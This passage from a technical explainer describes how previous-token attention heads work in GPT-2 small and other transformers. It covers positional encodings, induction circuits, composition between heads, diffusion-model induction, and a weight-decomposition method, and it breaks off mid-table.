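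GPT-2 small has heads of roughly this kind. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes six first-layer heads whose attention to earlier tokens decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. With that decay, the output in the example would rise by 0.9 to 1.1 per token. The calculation shows that such a repair is possible, and it fits the group sizes at which performance broke down. However, Yedidia did not identify which heads rebuild the signal.

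Yedidia gave the model a prompt consisting of one token repeated 1,024 times, recorded the residual stream at a given layer and subtracted its mean over positions. Since the token never changes, the resulting vectors depend only on position. He called them extended positional embeddings and found that they were almost the same whichever token he repeated.

The extended embeddings at layer 2 also form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original. But the two helices lie differently within it, so a head trained to read one would misread the other. When Yedidia averaged the extended embeddings in groups of ten just before L2H2, that head lost its attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 had little effect. L2H2 therefore needs the precise positions in the extended embeddings, while L4H11 mostly uses something else.

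### A rising score and a penalty on the current token

Gemma's previous-token head gives its highest score to the target position. This would be unreliable with GPT-2's helix, which turns so slowly that neighbouring positions have almost the same vector. In the circular part alone, position j is at (cos θj, sin θj). If the query points at a target position m, the score is cos(θ(j − m)), and the target's score exceeds its neighbours' by about θ²/2. If a full turn took 500 positions, θ would be 0.0126 radians and the difference only 0.00008, which other information in the residual stream could easily outweigh.

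Yedidia found that the early heads use a direction tangent to the helix instead. The score is sin(θ(j − m)), which rises by about θ, or 0.0126, per position near m. That is about 160 times the difference in the other scheme. But positions after m now score higher than m does.

The causal mask removes all positions after the current one, which leaves the current token with the highest score. L2H2 also attends less to tokens that match the current token. Since the current token always matches itself, this lowers its score and leaves the previous token with the highest score.

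Written as a formula, with Δ for the offset, the score is roughly

s(Δ) = −aΔ − P (if the token at offset Δ is the same as the current token)

where a is the slope and P the penalty. The table shows the resulting attention in a long text for a = 1.1 and P = 4.

| Offset | No penalty | With penalty | With penalty, previous token identical to current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
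| 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The slope is 1.1 so that offset 2 receives a third as much attention as offset 1, matching the ratio of 0.33 for L2H2 and L3H3. The previous token then receives nearly twice as much attention as all the others combined, as Yedidia describes for these two heads.

The last column shows the method failing on "very very". The penalty falls on both copies of the word, and most of the attention moves to the token before them. Yedidia saw such failures at repeated tokens in GPT-2 small. They are good evidence for the penalty, because a head that used only position would handle a repeated word like any other.

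He found the same lowered score at the current token in six early heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7.

### L4H11 as a collector of earlier signals

L4H11's raw scores have a different shape, with no dip at the current token and a clearly higher score at offset 1 than at the offsets on either side. Yedidia concluded that L4H11 collects the signals of the less exact heads before it.

He did not work out what L4H11 compares, but composition between heads offers a simple possibility. An early previous-token head adds W_OV x_(i−1) to the stream at position i. L4H11's score for position j then includes the term

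(W_OV x_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK x_j

where W_OV belongs to the early head and W_QK to L4H11. This term can be large when j is i − 1, because both sides then come from the same token. The softmax would also make the result much sharper than the input. If the early heads copy three times as much from offset 1 as from offset 2, L4H11's scores at those offsets might be 15 and 5. After exponentiation, the previous token would have about 22,000 times the weight of the one before it.

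Matching words this way would not be enough by itself, since the previous word may also have occurred a hundred tokens earlier. L4H11 would also need position information to rule out the distant copy, but it could be approximate. That would explain why averaging the extended embeddings in groups of ten impairs L4H11 so little, and why it has difficulty when two consecutive tokens are identical, as Yedidia observed.

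The blocking experiment supports part of this account by showing that L4H11 depends on attention to the previous token in earlier layers. But Yedidia blocked that attention in all 48 heads of layers 0 to 3. He did not remove the six early heads one by one, or patch their outputs into L4H11's queries alone. The claim that these six heads are L4H11's main inputs is therefore an inference from their attention patterns.

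### From "turtle" to "pirate"

Yedidia also tested whether later parts of the model use what L4H11 writes. His prompt contained several requests to repeat a string. The last string was "ninja turtle pirate", and the reply had reached "ninja". GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a probability of 99%.

To continue such a string, an induction head attends to an earlier token that came after "ninja", using information from previous-token heads about what came before each token. Yedidia edited L4H11's attention so that its output indicated that "pirate" came after "ninja", and he doubled that output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

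The edit changed the prediction to the specific word expected under the account, which is more informative than a general loss of accuracy would have been. However, it had little effect unless Yedidia doubled the output. He suggested that later layers also receive the previous token's identity from the other previous-token heads, whose outputs still encoded "turtle". The experiment therefore shows that the model can use L4H11's output in this way, but not that it normally depends on L4H11.

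### Evidence from the weights

Yedidia studied one model and presented most of his results as plots, often of a 50-by-50 section of the attention pattern on a single text. Later studies of GPT-2 small used more systematic methods and support some parts of his account better than others.

Kamoda and colleagues analysed the first layer without running the model on any text. There the input at each position is simply a token embedding e plus a position vector p, divided by a factor σ from layer normalisation. Substituting this into the attention score gives six terms. Before division by √d_head, the score is

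(e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j + e_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀ e_j + bᵀ p_j) / σ_j

Here b = W_Kᵀ b_Q, and b_Q is a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. The last two terms do not depend on the current token, so they raise or lower the score of position j by the same amount for every later position.

The term bᵀ p_j rises almost steadily with j, so together with the causal mask it favours recent tokens. Yedidia described the same rising score in L2H2, but here it appears in an earlier layer and is computed from the original position vectors. The term p_iᵀ W_QK p_j oscillates and is also high for nearby positions. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms concentrates attention on the nearest tokens. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with real attention on web text. At position 500, L0H7 behaved much as predicted, but L0H1 did not, because its token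 terms dominated.

The token term e_iᵀ W_QK e_j also contributes to L0H7's attention to the previous token. For the word fragment "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well this term picks out the tokens that often come just before a given token, using a measure on which chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. L0H7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12 first-layer heads. They connect this preference for common preceding tokens with detokenization, the process by which early layers combine fragments into whole words and names.

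On ordinary text, L0H7 could therefore look like a previous-token head partly because of the words themselves. In L0H1, the token term is highest when the two tokens are identical. This shows that a head's weights can detect a match, although L0H1 prefers matching tokens and L2H2 avoids them. The weight study does not cover L2H2, so the evidence for its penalty on the current token still comes from Yedidia's plots and the failures at repeated words.

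A 2025 analysis of positional kernels extends the separation of position and content to later layers. It splits each key into a part that depends on position, P_j, and a remainder, E_j. The exponentiated score is then a product:

exp(q_iᵀ (P_j + E_j) / √d_head) = exp(q_iᵀ P_j / √d_head) × exp(q_iᵀ E_j / √d_head)

Normalising the first factor over all visible positions gives the positional kernel. In the first layer, this kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. The kernels in GPT-2 small are either concentrated on the last few tokens, slowly decaying, or almost uniform. In the first layer, only L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 have concentrated kernels. L0H4 and L0H7 are also the two heads for which Yedidia's averaging mattered.

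Most of the other heads in the first two layers have broad kernels, while concentrated ones are common in layers 2 to 4. This fits Yedidia's sequence, in which heads with broad kernels come first and previous-token heads then use their output. But for the later layers, the analysis estimates P_j by averaging keys over about 500 text samples, and its author treats this estimate as a rough guide. The average includes everything in the key that varies with position, whether it comes from the original position vectors or from earlier heads.

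Experiments on a different behaviour support the claim that later layers read a processed form of position. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied why GPT-2 small attends heavily to the first position. They defined an effective positional encoding as the position vector plus the output of the first layer's MLP for that vector. Swapping these encodings between the first two positions reduced average attention to the first position from 0.563 to 0.035. Swapping only the position vectors at the same point in the network lowered it only to 0.557.

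This result also complicates Yedidia's explanation, which credits the extended embeddings to heads that attend broadly. The first MLP transforms the positional signal too, acting on each position separately. His method of repeating one token cannot distinguish the two contributions, because it records everything that has entered the residual stream. Adler and colleagues provide some evidence that attention contributes. They ranked heads by how far their outputs depart from a corpus average and identified five in layers 1 and 2 that encode the current token's position again: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7.

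### Heads that read position vectors directly

In other models, a learned position embedding can support direct lookup, though L4H11 in GPT-2 small does not seem to use it. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines L0H3 in a two-layer model without MLPs. It averages the head's behaviour over 500 batches of random tokens, then repeats the measurement with only the position vectors or only the token embeddings as input.

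When L0H3 receives only position vectors, its score peaks sharply at offset 1 and is lower and about equal at offsets 0 and 2, as in the ideal rotation-based head in Gemma. After the softmax, practically all the attention goes to the previous token. When the head receives only token embeddings, the scores are flat except for a high score at the beginning-of-text token. When it receives both, it divides most of its attention between the previous token and the beginning-of-text token. Offsets 0 and 2 get about 0.07 each.

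Another first-layer head in the same model attends mainly two tokens back. When its attention is computed from position vectors alone, 0.59 goes to offset 2, 0.28 to offset 1 and about 0.10 to offset 3.

L0H3 has the same kind of peak at offset 1 as L4H11, although no heads come before it. This weakens one of Yedidia's arguments, that a head cannot raise its score at offset 1 as a basic operation and so L4H11's peak must come from information that earlier heads supplied. The shape of L4H11's scores therefore does not show how the head works, and the case for an aggregator depends on the blocking and averaging experiments.

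Training can also produce simpler solutions when the task allows. Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 4*, trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token in sequences of four tokens. The layer failed without position embeddings and succeeded approximately with them. In a model with two embedding dimensions, the vector for the previous position moved to one side along a direction s during training, and the other three moved to the opposite side. The trained weights made sᵀ W_QK s negative, about −1.1, so the last position attended more to the vector on the opposite side from its own. This works for one fixed query position, but a model that must find the previous token from every position needs a more regular arrangement of position vectors, such as a helix.

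### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

The proof that a model without position encoding cannot have a sharp previous-token head does not apply to L4H11, because four layers precede it and GPT-2 small has position vectors. Yedidia's experiment averaged those vectors in groups of ten, which blurred them but left each group distinct from the next, so the model still had position encoding.

Even without any position vectors, a sequence of heads should be able to form such patterns, according to a 2024 proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that Barbero and colleagues cite. The text from the impossibility proof, a beginning-of-text token followed by the same word twice, shows how. Let b be the vector of the first token and x the vector of the repeated word. A first-layer head that attends equally to all visible positions reads the average

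x + (b − x)/i

at position i. The share of b is one half at the second position and one third at the third, so the two copies of the word now have different vectors, and a head in the next layer can give them different scores. The signal fades as the text grows. Between positions 100 and 101, the share of b changes by only about 0.0001. If the text had no distinct first token and consisted of one word repeated, the average would be the same everywhere, and no number of layers could recover the order.

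The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small also fail on repeated words, because they exclude the current token by its identity, not its position. The position vectors contain enough information to tell the two copies apart.

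## What a previous-token head writes and how induction heads use it

At position i, a head with perfect previous-token attention adds W_OV x_(i−1) to the residual stream. The stream there already contains the current token's embedding, and later layers must be able to distinguish the two.

### Recording the previous token

Suppose token A comes just before token B, with embeddings e_A and e_B. If W_OV were the identity matrix, the residual stream at B would become e_B + e_A. A later layer could detect from this sum that the tokens were neighbours, but not which came first. The head therefore has to move A's embedding into directions that token embeddings do not use.

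A previous-token head copies the previous token's identity but changes the directions that represent it, so "the previous token was A" looks different from "the current token is A". For example, suppose the residual stream has four coordinates, A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and W_OV moves the first two coordinates into the last two. The stream at a B that follows an A is then (0, 1, 1, 0), and at an A that follows a B it is (1, 0, 0, 1). If W_OV were the identity matrix, both would be (1, 1, 0, 0).

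Trained models do use separate directions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who studied two-layer models without MLPs. He found that the previous-token head copies information into a new subspace, and that the QK circuit of an induction head in the next layer maps it back to the usual token embedding.

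### Testing whether a head copies

Elhage and colleagues test for copying by checking whether attention to a token raises that token's own logit. With W_E for the matrix of token embeddings, they compute

M = W_U W_OV W_E

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column gives the change in all the logits when the head attends fully to that column's token, so a head that copies tokens has large positive numbers on the diagonal. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, the combination of tokens v raises the logits of that same combination. It might consist of plural words, or of one word with different capitalisations. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so the ratio

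(sum of eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

is near 0 for a random matrix and 1 if every eigenvalue is positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying for every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [ 4 3 ; −2 −1 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum ratio of 1. But attention to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3, so they can only show that a head copies on average. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues also saw heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is arguably copying but does not involve individual tokens.

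Olsson and colleagues measure copying by running a head on random tokens. They compute the share of the head's total logit increase that goes to the attended token and rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. In a 40-layer model, a head that repeats text literally scored 0.89. Another head, which helps to translate between English, French and German, scored only 0.20, although it attended to the right tokens in repeated random text. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output further.

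Both tests can miss a previous-token head, because the main component that reads its output is often another head rather than the unembedding. In the four-coordinate example, W_U would read only the first two coordinates, while the head writes only to the last two. Every entry of M would be zero, even though the head passes on the previous token's identity perfectly.

A suitable test has to include the reader. With P for the previous-token head and I for the induction head that reads its output, the relevant matrix is

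C = W_Eᵀ W_QK^I W_OV^P W_E

The entry in row a and column b is the contribution to the induction head's attention score, before scaling, when the current token is a and the token before the attended one is b. Large positive entries on the diagonal mean the two heads together match identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues computed this product for each pair of heads, weighted it by how strongly the earlier head attends to the previous token, and summed the diagonal. In small attention-only models, this sum correlated well with how accurately the later head found matches in repeated random text.

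### The sequence "A B … A", step by step

Suppose a model has read a beginning-of-text token followed by A, B, C, D and A, and has to predict the next token. B is a reasonable guess because it followed the first A.

In an early layer, the previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. At B, the stream becomes

x_3 = e_B + W_OV^P e_A

This mark is what Yedidia altered in GPT-2 small when he changed the prediction from "turtle" to "pirate".

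In a later layer, the induction head computes a key at every position. If its W_K reads the marks and ignores the tokens' own embeddings, the key at B represents A. The query at the second A comes from that token's own embedding. The score between the two positions is therefore

s_63 = e_Aᵀ W_QK^I W_OV^P e_A / √d_head

which is large if C has a large diagonal. At the other positions, the mark is some other token and the score is low. The induction head attends to B, reads B's own embedding, and writes W_OV^I e_B. This head does pass the output test for copying, since its output raises the logit of B.

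The table shows the attention from the second A when a match scores 8 and the beginning-of-text token scores 4 by default. The last two columns show what happens if the previous-token head writes its mark in the same directions as the tokens' own embeddings.

| Position | Token | Mark | Score, separate directions | Attention | Score, shared directions | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning of text | none | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.01 |
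| 2 | A | beginning of text | 0 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 3 | B | A | 8 | 0.98 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | D | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | A | D | 0 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.33 |

With shared directions, the query for A matches both copies of A and the token after the first one. The two copies of A get two thirds of the attention, so the head mostly predicts A again. If A had not occurred earlier, the head with separate directions would give more than 90% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Elhage and colleagues observed this resting behaviour in trained induction heads.

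A standard one-layer model cannot do this because a single head computes its score from the current token and the attended token, and B's embedding does not contain the information that A came before it.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because it works through the keys. Q-composition works through the queries and V-composition through the values. Two previous-token heads linked by V-composition act like one head that attends two tokens back, with W_OV^2 W_OV^1 as its combined OV circuit. This may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. But in the two-layer model they analysed, removing all V-composition between heads had little effect on the loss.

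Some models can also form induction heads without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence from GPT-2 for a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, in which an early head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. The mechanism uses Q-composition and needs position vectors in the residual stream, so RoPE models cannot use it in this form. GPT-2 small may combine it with the marks that Yedidia edited.

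### Evidence from weights and attention patterns

To find composition in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the product W_QK^I W_OV^P relative to the sizes of the two matrices. They measured size with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and subtracted the ratio expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, only one first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token and composed with several second-layer heads through their keys. A bug distorted the original plot of these values, and the team later added a corrected one.

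The signs of the eigenvalues provide a separate check. For all the induction heads, both the matching matrix C and the output matrix M had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. This check isn't circular, even though Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because of their strong composition, since a large matrix product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues, which would make the head avoid matches. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times.

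Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, described the weights of a complete circuit. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer, to recall the label of an item shown earlier in a sequence of items and labels. The first head writes to a subspace separate from the one that holds the token and position embeddings. When written in terms of tokens and positions, each weight matrix is dominated by a single diagonal. In the first layer, the diagonal links each position to the one before it, and in the second, it links the current token to an identical token that the first head has retrieved. The output matrix then converts what the second head retrieves into a prediction.

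Muşat and colleagues then studied a simplified model that appends each head's output to the stream instead of adding it, so the output can never overlap with what is already there. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data and training are idealised, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, whatever the model's size. Only three of the 19 grew large, one for each step: attending to the previous item, matching it, and outputting the label. A model that could learn only these three numbers formed its induction head slightly sooner. However, because the simplified model has separate directions built in, it cannot explain how an ordinary model learns to keep the mark apart from the token.

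In these small models, Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with exact previous-token attention. This recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by ablating the head, so the head's small deviations from the exact pattern have little effect on the loss. In the same test on the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The induction head therefore does more than the "A B … A" example suggests.

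### Building the previous token into the keys

If the previous-token head's job is to shift key information forward by one position, an architecture that does this directly should not need the head. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how every head computes its keys:

k_j(new) = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head has its own trained number α, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head works as usual. When it is 0, the key at B is the key of A, so a single head can match the second A to the position after the first A. The formula doesn't change the values, so the head still reads B once it attends there. At 0.5, both copies of A would match as strongly as B, as in the table's last two columns, so a clean induction head needs σ(α) to be close to 0.

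Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a longer context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In standard models with at least two layers, this gain rises abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), just as induction heads form. Standard one-layer models never make this jump, but the one-layer model with altered keys did. The two-layer model with altered keys made the jump earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

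This is strong evidence for the account of the circuit, because the change adds only a key from the previous position, and the model gains an ability it lacked. Previous-token heads may still do more than supply keys. Olsson and colleagues tried the change only in models with one or two layers, and they caution that larger models may learn from context in other ways.

They also ablated individual heads in small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the gain from context depended on induction heads. But these ablations kept every attention pattern as it was before the head was removed. Previous-token heads work by changing the keys of later heads, which changes those heads' attention patterns, so the test would miss their contribution.

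### Several previous-token heads for several induction heads

An induction circuit needs at least two heads, and trained models often have extra ones. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on short sequences made from images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give that character's label, which requires a head that marks each label with the character before it.

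Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues ablated heads in various combinations and found that each of the three was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads are therefore many-to-many.

All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and they could replace one another. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, while removing any other single head had almost no effect. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together.

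Singh and colleagues also fixed parts of the circuit throughout training to see which ones delay learning. Giving the model a head with perfect previous-token attention from the start changed the learning curve little, and the loss still fell in one sudden drop. When they also supplied the head's output, kept separate from the token's own embedding, the drop became much sharper, taking about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Learning where to attend was apparently not the main obstacle in this model. The second change both supplied the head's output and separated it from the token's embedding, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

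The remaining steps, matching the query to the mark and copying the label to the output, could each also delay the circuit's formation. More classes of characters made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower to learn.

### Previous-token and next-token heads in diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model starts with some or all of the tokens hidden behind a mask token and fills them in over several rounds, instead of generating text from left to right. Each position can read the tokens on both sides. In an ordinary model, the second A is visible and can supply the query for induction. In a masked diffusion model, every position still to be filled holds the same mask token, so the query has to come from the neighbours.

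In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only models of both types with the same architecture and data. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again, and measured how many nats the repetition added to the log-probability of the correct token. One-layer models of either type gained almost nothing. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the visible copy came before the masked token and 4.07 when it came after.

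In the first layer, one head attends from the masked position to the token on its left and another to the token on its right. The induction heads in the second layer look for a position with the same neighbours. For an induction head that relies on the left neighbour, the main part of the score, before scaling, is

(W_OV^P x_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK^I (W_OV^P x_(j−1))

The previous-token head contributes to both the query at the masked position i and the key at position j, so the circuit combines Q-composition with K-composition. Catruna and Radoi split the induction heads' attention scores into products of a query term and a key term. They found that the product with the same first-layer head on both sides contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other product contributed less than 2.4.

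They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output over texts without repetition. The table gives the results for six models, three with two layers and three with three layers. They had removed layer normalisation from all six.

| Layers | Gain from repetition, visible copy first | Loss of gain without previous-token head | Loss of gain without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
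| 2 | 3.54–3.88 nats | 2.07–2.47 nats | 1.62–2.11 nats |
| 3 | 4.51–4.73 nats | 3.00–3.30 nats | 2.16–3.30 nats |

In the model they plot, removing any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect. These models depend heavily on one previous-token head, unlike the model that Singh and colleagues studied, so the circuit is not always redundant. The two losses can add up to more than the whole gain because both heads feed the same copying step.

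Catruna and Radoi also tested cases where the left and right neighbours of a masked position supported different predictions. In one passage, token A appeared with only the left neighbour matching, and in another, token B appeared with only the right neighbour matching. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A.

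The models also use tokens slightly further away. The gain was 2.28 nats when only the nearest token on each side matched the earlier passage, and 4.29 nats when the nearest two on each side matched. Weaker first-layer heads attend two positions to the left or right, and removing one of them worsened prediction by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

The diffusion models' advantage comes from seeing tokens on both sides of the mask. When the only visible tokens nearby were the four to the left of the mask, the two-layer diffusion models gained 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for the ordinary models. With four visible on each side, the diffusion models gained 4.39 nats. All these models are small and have no MLPs, so it is still unknown whether large diffusion models, such as LLaDA, contain the same circuit.

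### Ruling out a name in GPT-2 small

Induction heads sometimes use the previous-token mark for something other than repeating text. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit of heads that produces this behaviour, in which the previous-token heads are L2H2 and L4H11.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes how these heads work together. The previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and". At the second "John", induction heads use this information to attend to "and". If they were completing a repeated phrase, they would then predict "and", but here their output signals that "John" has occurred before and where. At the end of the prompt,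 S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer attention away from both copies of "John". Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

In this circuit, the output of L2H2 and L4H11 passes through three more groups of heads before it affects the prediction, so a copying test based on logits would reveal little about what these two heads do. In parallel, duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first and provide much the same signal without a previous-token head.

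Nainani and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing all the connections outside it with averages. On the original type of prompt, the full model gave the correct name a log-probability 3.48 higher than the other name's, and the isolated circuit gave it one 3.12 higher. They then added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice and repetition alone no longer distinguished "John" from the correct answer, "Mary". The gap fell to 2.12 in the full model but only to 2.72 in the isolated circuit.

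The circuit's better score was an artefact of the ablation. The averaging had removed the paths by which a repeated "Mary" could reach the duplicate-token and induction heads, so the circuit could only suppress "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads, including the previous-token heads, and 92% of the connections overlapped. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the overlap was 85%. The same heads take part when the prompt changes, but these tests remove or keep whole sets of connections and do not measure how much L2H2 or L4H11 contributes individually.

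## Previous-token attention shared among the heads of one layer

The circuits described so far consist of whole heads. But most models have several heads that attend to the previous token, and the same weights might produce the pattern in more than one of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports such a case. Although L1H1 is an obvious candidate for the previous-token head in the model studied, one pair of weight components accounts for attention to recent tokens in most heads of the same layer.

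### How heads can share tasks

The outputs of a layer's heads add up in the residual stream, so several heads can each contribute part of a result. Together they can perform more tasks than there are heads. Suppose two heads can each attend from the current word back to "keep" and, when they do, add fixed amounts to three logits. A head that doesn't attend to "keep" attends to the first token instead and writes almost nothing.

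| Text so far | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "track" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | head 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| keep … at | head 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| keep … on | both | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The correct word leads by 1 each time. Each head favours another word on its own, so neither is a "track" head. Removing head 1 would make the model continue "keep … on" with "bay".

Researchers call this attention head superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the idea in 2023 and thought they had found it in a toy model, but later decided the model was not quite an example. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites a constructed case from 2024 in which two heads carry out five tasks.

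The same paper looks for sharing in trained models by splitting attention layers into smaller units, each of which attends between particular kinds of tokens. About 25% of these units span several heads. Induction, however, is mostly carried out by single heads, and the paper does not explain why some tasks have a dedicated head.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active inside questions beginning with "Which". The heads in layer 1 together carry the information forward from the word "Which", and three of them each explain more than 10% of the feature's variance over 10 million tokens.

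Heads can also depend on one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the second-layer heads of a transformer gave the correct token only about 0.8 of their attention on average. Sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others active often made the model perform worse, though it should have helped if the heads worked independently. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence of superposition.

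Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "attention head superposition" only when a layer performs more computations than there are heads sharing them. Previous-token attention shared among five heads is a distributed computation, but it need not be superposition in this sense.

### Splitting weight matrices into removable pieces

To look for mechanisms that cross the boundaries between heads, Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder:

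W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

When the matrix acts on a vector x, subcomponent c reads x along one direction, v_c, and writes along one direction, u_c, contributing u_c (v_cᵀ x) to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and their directions need not be perpendicular, so the method can separate features in superposition.

Many different sums give the same matrix. VPD looks for one in which the model uses only a few subcomponents at any one token and the rest can be removed. An auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at each token as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask with a value between g and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays intact, while the mask for one with a g of 0 can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should stay nearly the same regardless.

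VPD chooses some masks at random and finds others by searching for the values that change the predictions most. Without this adversarial search, training could produce subcomponents that have nothing to do with how the model works. For example, two such subcomponents might contribute +5 and −5 along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that removes all the unneeded parts together. The search can expose them by removing only one, which shifts the result by 5. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on many tokens, which helps separate mechanisms that the model uses on different occasions.

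Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. According to the web version of the paper (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The model regularly uses about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents and needs an average of 205 at any one position.

The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. Keeping only the subcomponents whose importance exceeds 0.1 raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model reached after 11% of its training compute. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the predictions differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence is 25 and the predictions no longer resemble the original's. The subcomponents therefore cannot be removed in every combination, although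 training aimed for that.

One result suggests that the subcomponents are not just a product of the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (They used a different criterion for "in use" in this test.) The comparison methods, which decompose activations instead of weights, used more components when more were available.

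### One attention score as a sum over pairs

The query matrices of a layer's six heads, stacked on top of one another, form a single matrix with 768 rows, of which 128 belong to each head. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction, v_c, and six pieces of writing vector, u_c^h, one for each head h. A key subcomponent e likewise has a reading direction w_e and six pieces z_e^h. Leaving out the small remainders, the attention score in head h is

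s_ij^h = Σ_c Σ_e (v_cᵀ x_i) × ((u_c^h)ᵀ R^(j−i) z_e^h) × (w_eᵀ x_j) / √d_head

where R is the RoPE rotation by one step. The factors on the left and right depend on the text but are the same in every head. The middle factor depends on the head and the offset but not on the text. Layer 1 has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in regular use, so at most 720 pairs contribute to each score.

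If a pair's two reading directions read nearly the same value at every token, the pair contributes a score that varies only with offset. The same is true of the ideal previous-token head for Gemma 7B, where every token has the same query and the same key. But here one pair can contribute to several heads at once, with a different strength in each.

In the two-frequency example from Gemma, the previous token received 0.74 of the attention with a strength of 6 and eight visible positions. Suppose the same pair has a strength of 6 in one head, 3 in a second and 1.5 in a third, and nothing else affects the scores.

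| Strength of the pair in the head | Attention to previous token | After removing the query subcomponent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.125 |

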